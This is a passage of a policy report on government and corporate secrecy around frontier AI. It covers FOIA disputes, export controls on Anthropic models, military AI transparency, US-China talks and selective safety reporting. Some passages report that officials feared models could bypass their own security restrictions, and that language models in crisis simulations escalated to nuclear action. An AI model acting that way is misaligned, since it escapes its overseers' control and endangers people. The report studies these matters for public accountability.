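| Records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners, dated 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 covers information properly classified under an executive order, as the D.C. Circuit (2025) restated in another case. Exemption 3 covers information that another law protects, here the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Exemption 4 covers confidential business information, and the government says the trusted partners' names come from confidential customer lists. Exemption 5 covers certain internal communications, including legal advice and advice to the president.

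The claim under Exemption 1 is surprising, because the official who spoke in August implied that the framework was unclassified. The official may have been mistaken or imprecise. If only part of the document is classified, the agencies should release the rest, but they say no part can reasonably be separated. Someone may have classified the framework after the official spoke. Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify a document after they receive a request for it, but only document by document and with the involvement of an agency's senior leadership. The letter says disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security, which does not exactly match the wording of any of the order's three classification levels. The White House also went through the framework with company staff on 4 August. If it was already classified, the staff would have needed security clearances, and the news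 reports do not say whether they had them.

The other exemptions fit some records better than others. The 2015 law protects information that companies share about cyber threats, so it is not obvious why it would cover a framework for reviewing models. The part of Exemption 5 that protects internal deliberation normally covers advice given before a decision, so it fits the draft order better than a framework officials had called complete. The privilege for presidential communications is broader and can cover a final document.

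The draft order, dated nine days before Trump signed the final version, is the only record the government identified on its legal authority for the review. Protect Democracy complains that officials have not named any statute that authorizes the framework. A purely voluntary programme may not need one, because officials need no special powers to ask companies to cooperate, but they would need legal authority to block a release.

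A judge can make the government justify each exemption it claims. Courts review an agency's decision to withhold records afresh, with the burden on the agency, as a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado explains. Judges usually defer to the government on classified information, which may weaken this check. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions by 6 November. On 3 December, officials met companies to set dates for safety audits under a separate voluntary accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) mentions no plan to publish the review framework.

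Outsiders still learned the framework's title, date and length from the index. They also learned that officials had been clearing partners for early access to a covered model since 25 June, more than a month before the framework was finished. The government admitted having the records instead of trying to give a Glomar response, so Protect Democracy can at least contest its reasons for withholding each one.

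### The suspension of Anthropic's models

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of sensitive technology, sent Anthropic a directive about two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Protect Democracy, the directive led to public access being suspended worldwide within ninety minutes, and nobody had used this export-control authority to restrict access to an AI model before. At first, Anthropic could restore Mythos 5 only to trusted partners, whom the government has not named. The bureau lifted all its controls on both models on 30 June.

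Protect Democracy is not a neutral source, because it is suing the bureau, and its complaint does not name the specific export rule. But FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* also reports that the government used export controls in June. Officials said they feared that the models could bypass their own security restrictions, and they lifted the controls a few weeks later, after agreeing on safeguards with Anthropic.

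The suspension did not depend on Executive Order 14409. Section 3(c) of the order stops officials from treating the review as a licensing requirement, but it does not limit their powers under other laws. A company deciding whether to join the voluntary review would know that the government had recently cut off a competitor's newest models in ninety minutes. The Congressional Research Service suggests that lawmakers may want to consider how the suspension affects companies' compliance with the order.

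This shows that officials could act quickly against a company without publishing their criteria. It does not show that they were wrong about the danger, or that they keep the framework secret so that they can act this way. They would have had good reason to act quickly if they had just discovered that a model's safeguards could fail.

In a separate case, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the Defense Department had unlawfully labelled Anthropic a risk to its supply chain. The department had applied the label earlier in 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, Lin found that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticizing the government, and she called their argument an "empty invocation of national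 security". The ruling is good evidence that some officials have used security as a pretext against an AI company. But it concerns a different department and a different power, and does not settle whether the June suspension was lawful.

### Competing explanations for the secrecy

The need to protect cyber methods is the best explanation for secrecy about the benchmark. The White House has argued that some of the evaluation must stay secret, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*. In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) agrees that the government should withhold details that could help someone carry out a cyberattack. But he says it could do this without hiding the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. From what has leaked, much of the framework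 concerns who may handle a model and how to log its use. Knowing the exact security arrangements might help an attacker, but knowing the definition of "state of the art" probably wouldn't help much.

Commercial confidentiality accounts for more of the withheld pages. The messages about trusted partners make up 28 of the 30 records, and a developer may not want competitors to know who its customers are. Naming the partners could also show hackers which organizations have early access to a powerful model. Neither concern explains why officials can't publish the criteria for choosing partners. The government did not cite Exemption 4, which covers confidential business information, for the framework itself.

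Semafor suggests that the government has little worth hiding yet, because the science of testing AI is young and private companies know more about safety than officials do. The framework's seven pages, its undefined terms and CAISI's small budget are consistent with this. But a short document can still be sensitive, and the classified benchmark may be much more developed. If the framework is thin, the claim that releasing it would cause grave damage is harder to believe. Officials might be embarrassed to publish a thin document, but Executive Order 13526 forbids them to classify information to prevent embarrassment.

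Secrecy may also help officials keep their discretion over companies. Nobody outside the review can show that officials treated two developers differently, and a company that is unsure whether its next model is covered has a reason to stay on good terms with them. Londoño warns that secrecy may lead people to suspect favouritism when officials approve a model and a grudge when they object to one. The undefined terms and the June suspension show how much freedom officials have, but not that they kept the framework secret to preserve it.

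These critics and Semafor disagree partly because they see the review's purpose differently. Londoño thinks it is meant to give the public a second opinion on a company's safety claims, which a secret review can't do. Semafor thinks it is really for giving the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which secrecy doesn't prevent. The order's text is closer to Semafor's view. It is about protecting networks and infrastructure, and contains no statement that the government will certify models as safe. But when a company announces that its model has been through the review, people may well still take that as reassurance.

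The official's remark in August shows that officials chose not to publish the framework, and they could have published a summary instead. The evidence does not yet show strategic ambiguity, because nothing shows that they wanted to keep a particular audience in doubt. Developers are the most plausible audience, but the NSA would keep its tests secret even if it had no interest in making developers cautious. The draft order of 24 May includes discussion between Cairncross's office and government lawyers about legal authority. It might show how much freedom officials wanted to keep, but the government withheld it.

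## What do states show and hide about military AI?

The US review covers AI models before companies release them. Armed forces then adapt some of those models for their own use, and outsiders see even less of that work. Weapons on public display reveal little about the software inside them. At a parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025, China showed large uncrewed submarines, four-legged robots and drones meant to fly beside crewed fighters. Analysts could measure the vehicles from photographs, but they could not tell whether a drone could choose a target by itself or needed an operator with a working radio link. A software update could add or remove that ability without changing how the drone looks.

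An armed force may not know how its own software will behave. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an experiment in which five off-the-shelf language models played national decision-makers in simulated crises. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. A general who relied on such a model could not tell a rival what the model would do in a crisis, even if he wanted to. The law professor Ashley Deeks uses the phrase "double black box" for secret government use of software that is itself hard to understand.

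### Telling military models from civilian ones

A country may know that a rival has a powerful model but not what the rival uses it for. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) examines this problem for foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Hickey, who wrote the paper while at OpenAI, borrows two ideas from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Distinguishability is how easily other states can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones, and integration is how widely both sectors have built it into their work. Low distinguishability means inspectors need more information to judge what they are looking at, and high integration makes that information more likely to expose military weaknesses. Technologies with both problems are the hardest to monitor, and Hickey includes foundation models among them.

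He looks for the difference between civilian and military AI at four points:

- **Inputs.** Developers need data, algorithms and computing power for any model. Computers that a country bought for climate modelling could also run simulations for military planners. Hickey thinks computing power is still the most promising input to monitor.
- **Capabilities.** A model that helps doctors with diagnoses could help medics decide whom to treat first on a battlefield. The more general a model is, the less it costs to convert.
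- **Uses.** Developers adapt a trained model and connect it to other tools. A system that plans deliveries for a retailer could plan them for an army.
- **Deployment.** An armed force may have to test the system under military conditions, connect it to weapons and make it work with older equipment. The longer and more expensive this is, the better the chance that outsiders will notice.

Hickey's historical comparison is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a class of ground-launched missiles. Fujimoto and Benz explain that the treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell the two apart with a neutron detector because their warheads were arranged differently.

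Nobody has an instrument like the neutron detector for AI. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside neural networks, but Fujimoto and Benz say the methods for doing so do not yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept. Even a perfect reading of a model might not show whether it is used for military purposes. The detector identified an object with one purpose, while the same unaltered model can answer questions from both tourists and targeting officers.

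Hickey draws on the INF case to propose red lines for military competition, more information sharing, the use of AI to help countries monitor each other, and limits on particular weapon platforms. Platform limits avoid the hardest part of the problem, because inspectors can count drones without deciding what a model is for. But they could not learn from the count how much the drones can do without a human.

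### The United States

The US government often announces who supplies its military AI without saying what the AI does. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It later gave its staff a version of Google's Gemini through the site GenAI.mil, and announced agreements to put models from OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and others on classified networks. Outsiders therefore know many of the suppliers and some of the maximum prices, but mostly don't know which tasks the models perform, how often they are wrong or who checks their work.

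Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, explain why neither side of such a contract has much reason to say more. Governments don't want to reveal where they use AI in diplomacy and security, and vendors have commercial and contractual reasons not to discuss failures. They argue that the most consequential uses are therefore the least visible. They searched the titles and abstracts of 79,954 research papers and found only 12 about evaluating AI for foreign policy. The search would not have found classified evaluations, so governments may be testing much more than the public can read about.

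American policy on autonomous weapons is also loose. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but does not specify those levels. The government has explained in writing that "appropriate" is flexible because the right level depends on the weapon and the situation. Officials therefore left the rule open deliberately, though they could have set minimum levels for particular kinds of weapon. Their stated reason is to keep the rule workable, and nothing in it suggests that they wanted to keep a rival uncertain.

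On 31 July 2026 The War Horse, a nonprofit news organization that covers the military, requested records created by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, his deputies and other senior officials to learn how they use AI. Among other things, it wanted to know whether they had entered classified or sensitive information into commercial AI tools. Democracy Defenders Fund's *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership's Records* (2026) announced a lawsuit on The War Horse's behalf on 15 September.

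The fund, which is representing one side, calls the department's conduct a refusal to disclose, but it describes only a missed legal deadline. Agencies normally have 20 working days to answer a request under the Freedom of Information Act and often take longer, so the silence may be due to strategy, reluctance or a backlog. On this evidence, the case does not meet the first condition for deliberate ambiguity, a documented choice to withhold. The department might have good reason to withhold some of the records, since a foreign spy could learn a lot from the questions a defence secretary asks a chatbot during a war. That reason is weaker for a summary of which tools officials use and what rules they follow.

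### China

At the parade, China showed the vehicles but withheld details that would help an enemy fight them, as other armed forces do. Foreign doubt about the software may suit Beijing, but ordinary military confidentiality is enough to explain the secrecy, and no public document shows that Beijing wanted to create that doubt.

China's position on autonomous weapons is a better candidate for strategic ambiguity. At United Nations talks in April 2018, its diplomats said they wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. China's position paper gave such weapons five characteristics: they are lethal, operate without human control during their entire task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that go beyond what humans expect.

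In 2022 China proposed separating "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from "acceptable" ones, which may be highly autonomous as long as humans keep control of them. An unacceptable weapon has five characteristics, one of which is that it can't be switched off, so a drone that finds and attacks its own targets but has an off switch would not count as unacceptable. Few commanders would want a weapon with all five. China can therefore support a ban on unacceptable weapons while developing almost any weapon it is likely to want. Other governments can't easily tell where China thinks human control ends.

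This comes closer to passing the test than anything else here. China chose the wording and put it in writing for the other governments at the talks, and it could have adopted a broader definition. But the papers show only that it chose a narrow one. It may have done so to keep others unsure, because it really objects only to weapons that nobody can control, or because its diplomats and its army had not agreed on anything more precise.

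### Israel

Most of what the public knows about Israel's targeting software comes from journalists and their sources. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call published the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who had served during the war in Gaza. They said a system called Lavender had at one point marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They also said the army had checked a sample of Lavender's results and found it about 90 percent accurate, and that officers often spent around 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

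The army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources and said that analysts had to examine every target independently. The army's and the officers' accounts differ most on what the human reviewer did, and outsiders can't settle that without records of individual decisions. The officers spoke anonymously and described one period of the war, so their account may not apply to later practice.

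Suppliers may not know how a military uses their AI either. In February 2025, an Associated Press investigation reported that Israel's military had greatly increased its use of commercial AI from Microsoft and OpenAI after the Hamas attack of October 2023. Microsoft said in May that it had found no evidence of people using its technology to harm anyone in Gaza, but that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers. In September, after *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's systems, the company cut off some of the unit's services. Because these were ordinary commercial products, a list of what Microsoft had sold would not have shown how the unit used them.

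Israel declines to comment on whether it has nuclear weapons, but it has spoken publicly about its military AI. The army has advertised some of its systems, and in November 2023 its website described one called Habsora ("the Gospel") that helped it produce targets quickly. It also answered the reports about Lavender with a specific denial. Depending on whether it was true, that denial was either a correction or a deception, and neither would be strategic ambiguity. Much of the remaining secrecy comes from a wish to protect intelligence methods.

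### Countries that leave their alignment unclear

A government can also leave others unsure whose technology and rules it will adopt. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, studies South Korea, Singapore and India, which have advanced technology industries and close ties to both the United States and China. Committing early to one side could leave such a country with equipment that doesn't work with the other's, regulations that block trade, or political ties it comes to regret. Tran argues that these states may be deliberately ambiguous to avoid those risks.

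Tran describes three strategies. A state can delay a decision and hedge against both outcomes. It can side with one great power on some matters and with the other on the rest. Or it can act as an intermediary, offering standards or certification that both might accept. This last strategy depends on Washington and Beijing being unable to check each other's claims about AI, which gives a third country with trusted institutions something to offer them.

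The theory had an early test in November 2026, when all three countries joined the United States in a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, including against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology (VOA, 2026). China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed exclusive groupings. Signing made the three countries less ambiguous about supply chains. But Tran's strategies include siding with one power on some matters, so the theory is hard to test this way, because a refusal to sign would have fit it equally well. Delay does not prove intent either, since a government may be slow because its ministries disagree.

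### Does AI make hiding harder or easier?

Nuclear powers keep some of their missiles on submarines or trucks as a second-strike force, which is meant to survive a surprise attack and retaliate. In 2017 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that better sensors and more accurate weapons were making such forces easier to find and destroy. AI might speed up this trend, because software can combine images and signals from many sources faster than people can.

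In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), Edward Geist of the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, stresses that AI can help a state hide its weapons. The state could use AI to produce convincing decoys and false signals, or to mislead the software that analyses a rival's sensor data. This could make the rival less certain where the weapons are.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes how drones could watch for missile trucks over long periods and sensors could listen for submarines in narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. But an attacker would have to track all the trucks at once, send their positions to its weapons and hit them before they moved. Small underwater drones have little power and communicate poorly, and monitoring the sea routes would take an enormous number of sensors. Horowitz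 thinks this would require progress in batteries and electronics as well as AI.

Suppose a country has 20 missile trucks, and an attacker has a 90 percent chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 20 is about 12 percent. If the chance for each truck is 99 percent, the chance of destroying all 20 is about 82 percent. A modest improvement in detection can therefore matter a great deal when detection is already good. If the country adds 80 decoys and the attacker's software mistakes a quarter of them for real trucks, the attacker also has 20 false targets to hit and needs about twice as many missiles.

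Both sides of the dispute may be right about what AI can do and disagree about which use will improve faster. The evidence that would settle this is mostly secret, since a navy that learned to find submarines would probably not publish its method. Horowitz says there is not yet enough evidence to decide how AI will affect nuclear stability. Hickey notes that foundation models make false information cheaper to produce but also make large amounts of data easier to analyse, so they could either increase or reduce what rivals can see overall.

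Better concealment would not always make war less likely. It would protect a retaliatory force, but it could also hide preparations for an attack or leave commanders unsure whether their own picture of events is accurate.

Horowitz calls a situation stable when neither side feels pressure to strike first, provided both want to avoid war. He ties stability to confidence, because states that trust their second-strike forces have less reason to take dangerous risks with AI. A state that fears losing its missiles might prepare to launch them as soon as its sensors report an attack, which leaves less time for a person to notice a mistake. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it had malfunctioned. Horowitz worries that a future officer might trust an AI system too much to do the same. Developers would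 also have to train an AI warning system largely on simulated attacks, because there are hardly any real ones.

He expects this danger to change over time. People tend to trust a new technology too much at first, and may later trust it too little, before their expectations match what it can do. A reliable system could help, because an earlier warning gives leaders longer to think. He also doubts that armed forces will rush to automate nuclear decisions, since they want their weapons to work and to keep control of them.

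If confidence matters this much, falsely claiming a capability could be more dangerous than hiding a real one. A state that pretends it can find submarines may persuade its rival to keep missiles ready to fire, whereas hiding a working method leaves the rival confident until the method leaks.

### The US-China talks

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. When Trump visited China in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September officials proposed a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents that threaten national security. Sedensky's *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted more transparency between the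 two leading AI powers. Days later Trump and Xi agreed to set up the channel, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

Such a channel is meant to stop an accident from looking like an attack. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company during a test, for example, Washington could warn Beijing before Chinese officials decided how to retaliate. But Beijing would have to decide whether to believe the warning, because a government that had ordered the attack might send the same message. An honest warning would also reveal something about what the agent could do, so a government might wait to see whether the other side had noticed the break-in.

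Bessent said on 10 November that the United States and China also expected to exchange ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging test methods reveals less than exchanging results, since a government can explain how it runs a test without giving the score. It may still be reluctant to share its best tests, and the United States keeps its cyber benchmark classified. VOA reported that, as of mid-November, the alert channel was not yet working and the two sides still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

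Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody had announced what these would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough, though it said China's account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI.

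Bessent made the most specific claim. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he told CNBC the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The second commitment is narrower than the first because it covers only major actions. Later in the interview, he spoke only of launching a major operation. An army could meet that last standard even if drones chose their own targets, as long as a general had approved the offensive.

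The Chinese version is less specific. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua as saying that Xi told Trump they should "ensure that AI remains under human control". Xi does not mention military decisions in that quotation, so each government can describe the agreement in its own way. The vagueness may be deliberate, but the statements would look much the same if the two leaders had left the details for later.

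Horowitz suggests a narrower step, an Autonomous Incidents Agreement modelled on the 1972 agreement under which the American and Soviet navies tried to avoid dangerous encounters at sea. It would let armed forces exchange information about deploying systems that use machine learning, and could build on talks the United States and China already hold about incidents at sea. Participants would have to disclose to each other where they had deployed some of these systems, but would not have to agree on which models are military.

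## What do AI developers keep secret, and what are their safety claims then worth?

An army or a government agency that buys a frontier model learns about it mainly from the company that built it. Companies publish a lot about new models, including long testing reports, but they also choose what to leave out, and how far a reader should believe the rest depends on those omissions.

### What companies withhold

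OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, from March 2023, gave no details of the model's size, training data, computing power or training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety. Competition is a plausible reason, since a rival could save months by copying a method that works. OpenAI may also have had a legal reason, because a list of training data would help authors and publishers who sue AI companies for copying their work.

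Companies also publish test scores without the full results. Someone trying to make a weapon could learn from a model's best answers about pathogens, and published test questions might soon end up in other models' training data. But full results would also show which tests went badly. Companies have to consider liability when they report incidents, because a frank account may become evidence in a lawsuit.

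Theft is the main worry about the model itself, because a thief who copied the file could run it without paying for its training. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Acharya and Delaney argue that the models companies keep inside their laboratories are the first to become useful for cyberattacks and designing biological weapons. Rivals therefore have the most reason to steal these models, which outsiders know least about. Acharya and Delaney want more oversight of them without exposing them to rival companies, hackers or foreign governments.

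Most of these reasons would apply even if the company gained nothing from anyone's doubt, so they count as ordinary confidentiality under the test used for states.

### How far ahead are undisclosed models?

Companies use their new models internally before they announce them. *Under the Radar*, published by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration, claims that in early 2026 undisclosed models were about two months ahead of the best public ones, but it doesn't show how it arrived at that figure. Its example is o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024 and released four months later. The example shows how long a release can take, but o3 was no longer undisclosed during those months, so it doesn't show how far ahead undisclosed models are.

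Acharya and Delaney give a similar example. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it had another model that had performed at gold-medal level on the problems of a leading mathematics competition, and it did not plan to release it for months. This model, too, is known only because OpenAI chose to disclose it. Acharya and Delaney describe such internal models as "considerably ahead" of public ones but give no figure.

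A proper estimate of a company's lead over public models would need the date when the company first had a model with a given ability and the date when the public could first use an equally capable one. Companies seldom publish the earlier date. The estimate would also have to convert the time between the two dates into a difference in capability. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubled every four months, a model two months ahead could complete tasks about 40 percent longer. If progress were slower, a two-month lead would mean a smaller difference.

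The America First Policy Institute thinks the gap is probably widening, because companies now often give a new model to selected cyber defenders before releasing it to everyone. It also thinks internal models help build their successors, which would let a leading company extend its lead. It gives no figures for either point.

The institute is mainly concerned that the government may not know about these models either. The export controls of June 2026 named Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Some reports suggested that Anthropic finished training a successor to Mythos later that month. If so, the controls did not apply to it. The institute reads Executive Order 14409 as covering only models that a company plans to release, though it concedes that the order also mentions models "under development" and does not make clear what that involves. It adds that the government cannot see the work of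 Safe Superintelligence, a company that has never released a model.

It suggests that officials could extend the voluntary review to internal models, require companies to hand them over for testing, or have companies report their best internal capabilities every month or so. All three options would inform officials but not the public, who would still have to guess how far ahead the internal models were.

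### What investors and regulators want to hear

A company has reason to persuade investors that its models are highly capable, because investors pay more for a company that seems to be ahead. It also has reason to persuade regulators that its models have no dangerous abilities, because regulators may delay or restrict models that do. For example, a model that stays below the US review's cyber threshold avoids the review's limits on who can use it.

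The company can give investors and regulators different impressions without lying to either. Suppose its model breaks into a practice network in 2 out of 10 attempts. The company can tell investors that the model has broken into a network by itself, and tell regulators that it fails 80 percent of the time. Investors and regulators can read each other's documents, and investors can sue a company that misleads them, so its public statements are more likely to differ in emphasis than to contradict each other outright. The company is less constrained in private meetings.

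Developers can also have incentives to exaggerate danger. A large company may overstate a risk to regulators if it expects the resulting rules to burden smaller rivals more. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to release may also serve as advertising.

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, according to a photo caption in Ben-Sasson (2026), *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* The Wall Street Journal's *Anthropic's AI Finds Crack in Quantum-Proof Encryption Standards* reports that its shares rose 15.5 percent eleven days later. News had leaked over the weekend that its models had found a weakness in a new kind of encryption, though the company did not publish the work until that evening. One day's price doesn't show why people bought the shares, and Anthropic had also announced a famous mathematical result that month. But a newly listed company would benefit if investors took such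 a discovery as evidence of its models' ability.

### What a reported pass is worth

Selective reporting can weaken a safety claim even when every published result is accurate. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 models are safe and 200 are not, and that a test passes 90 percent of the safe ones and 30 percent of the unsafe ones. If each developer runs the test once, 720 safe models and 60 unsafe ones pass. A reader who learns that a model passed can be 92 percent confident (720/780) that it is safe, up from 80 percent.

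Now suppose each developer may run three such tests, independent of one another, and reports only that its model passed one. The probability that a safe model fails all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand, so about 799 of the 800 safe models pass at least one. The probability that an unsafe model fails all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent, so about 131 of the 200 unsafe models also pass at least one. Confidence that a model with a reported pass is safe is now 799/930, or 86 percent. The result is the same whether the developer runs all three tests or stops at its first pass.

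Full results from all three tests would tell the reader much more:

| Tests passed out of three | Safe models | Unsafe models | Chance that the model is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 583 | 5 | 99% |
| 2 | 194 | 38 | 84% |
| 1 | 22 | 88 | 20% |
| 0 | 1 | 69 | 1% |

A developer can truthfully announce a pass whether its model passed all three tests or only one. Full results would put the reader's confidence that the model is safe at 99 percent in the first case and 20 percent in the second, but the bare announcement puts it at 86 percent in both. With ten tests, nearly every unsafe model would pass at least one, so an announced pass would leave confidence at about 80 percent, where it started.

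The calculation treats tests as independent, but tests of the same model tend to share blind spots. If they always gave the same result, running more of them would not help an unsafe model pass, and a single pass would still be worth 92 percent. Real cases fall somewhere between these extremes. The calculation also treats safety as all-or-nothing and assumes pass rates that nobody knows. Still, readers need to know how many tests a developer ran before they can judge the one it describes. A developer could solve much of the problem by announcing its tests in advance and reporting every result, and evaluators embedded in the company could confirm that it had.

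US officials reported selectively in the same way after the Nevada tests, when they published the thyroid study and shelved the leukaemia one.

A late report distorts the record in a similar way, but only temporarily. OpenAI was late in disclosing the breach of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Until a company discloses an incident, its customers and regulators judge it on a record that looks cleaner than it is. If companies usually take three months to report an incident, customers and regulators can infer almost nothing from a clean record over the last two months. Delay can be innocent, since investigators need time to find out what happened and an early account may be wrong. A company could address this by reporting at once that an incident had happened and explaining it later.

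### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic instead gave access to large technology companies and to organizations that maintain widely used software, so that they could repair their systems first.

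Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic described a few that programmers had already fixed, among them a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It withheld the details of the rest because over 99 percent of the flaws were still unrepaired and attackers could have used the information to break in.

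This left the headline number hard to check. Experts hired by Anthropic had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its rating of the flaw's severity in 89 percent of them. The figure of thousands depended on the other reports being about as good. Anthropic also published hashes of some unreleased reports. A hash is a short code calculated from a document that changes if the document does. Anyone who later reads a report can therefore confirm that Anthropic had already written it in April, but the hash doesn't show whether the flaw is real.

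Some sceptics thought Anthropic was advertising. AISLE, a company that sells its own AI tools for finding flaws, gave small, cheap models the pieces of code containing some of the flaws Anthropic had described. All eight models spotted one of the most prominent, in the operating system FreeBSD. AISLE concluded that the model mattered less than the system around it. But AISLE had already told the models where to look, and finding a flaw in one short piece of code is much easier than finding it in millions of lines. The experiment shows that Mythos Preview was not the only model able to recognize these flaws, but not that the others would have found them unaided.

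UK AISI ran its own tests of Mythos Preview. The model succeeded 73 percent of the time on the institute's hardest set of hacking exercises, which earlier models could not solve a year before. The institute also tested whether it could take over a simulated company network, a 32-step attack that the institute estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, which is also made by Anthropic.

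These tests confirmed that the model was unusually good at attacking networks. They did not measure how many flaws it had found in real software, so they neither confirmed nor refuted the claim that it had found thousands. The simulated network had no human defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. Whether Anthropic needed to restrict the release depends partly on the answer.

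Anthropic lost some sales by restricting the release, which makes its warning more believable than a boast that required no sacrifice. The loss may have been small, though, if Anthropic lacked the computers to serve the public or if the publicity brought in other customers. It has since published work that outsiders can examine. In July it disclosed an attack on HAWK, a proposed method of signing digital messages, and said it had found the attack with Mythos Preview, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*.

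### Proofs that anyone can check

In mathematics, a company can prove some of its claims while keeping its model secret. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a computer language for writing mathematics. A small program checks every step of a Lean proof and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. Readers can therefore verify these proofs without trusting OpenAI or knowing anything about the model.

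People still have to confirm that the Lean statement means the same as the manuscript's claim, since a correct proof of an easier statement would also pass. Some results had no Lean proof, and OpenAI warned that these could contain errors.

Even if every proof is correct, readers learn little about how often the model fails. A model that solved 722 of 800 problems is far more reliable than one that solved 722 of 100,000. Readers would also need to know how much help the model had from people and how many computers it used. The proofs show what the model achieved at its best, which is enough for anyone who wants to use the theorems.

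A safety claim is harder to prove because it is about what a model will not do. Nobody can write a Lean proof that a frontier model will never help a criminal, partly because nobody can define precisely what counts as "help".

### The cryptographic discoveries of late 2026

In the last week of November and first week of December 2026, AI companies and the US government made several statements about encryption, only some of which outsiders could check.

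Most encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time. The RSA method relies on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers. Elliptic-curve methods rely on a problem involving the same kind of curve as Dual EC. A large quantum computer could solve both problems, so in 2024 NIST published "post-quantum" standards based on different ones. Two of these standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions.

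On 30 November Anthropic released four papers on lattices, based on work by an unreleased Claude model. One gives a quantum algorithm that solves some of the problems behind the standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA faster than earlier methods, but only at enormous sizes. In a simpler case, a method that takes a million times *n* steps is faster than one that takes *n*² steps only when *n* is above a million. Anthropic said that its algorithm is far slower than existing attacks at the sizes people actually use, but that the result reduced its long-term confidence in the structured lattices used by the two standards.

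Outside cryptographers could test this by following the mathematics, although no one could run the algorithm because no quantum computer is remotely large enough. According to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*, Anthropic had sent drafts to cryptographers and the government, and it also published its main claims in Lean. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, which MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* describes as 21 independent cryptographers, agreed that the attack falls far short of breaking either standard.

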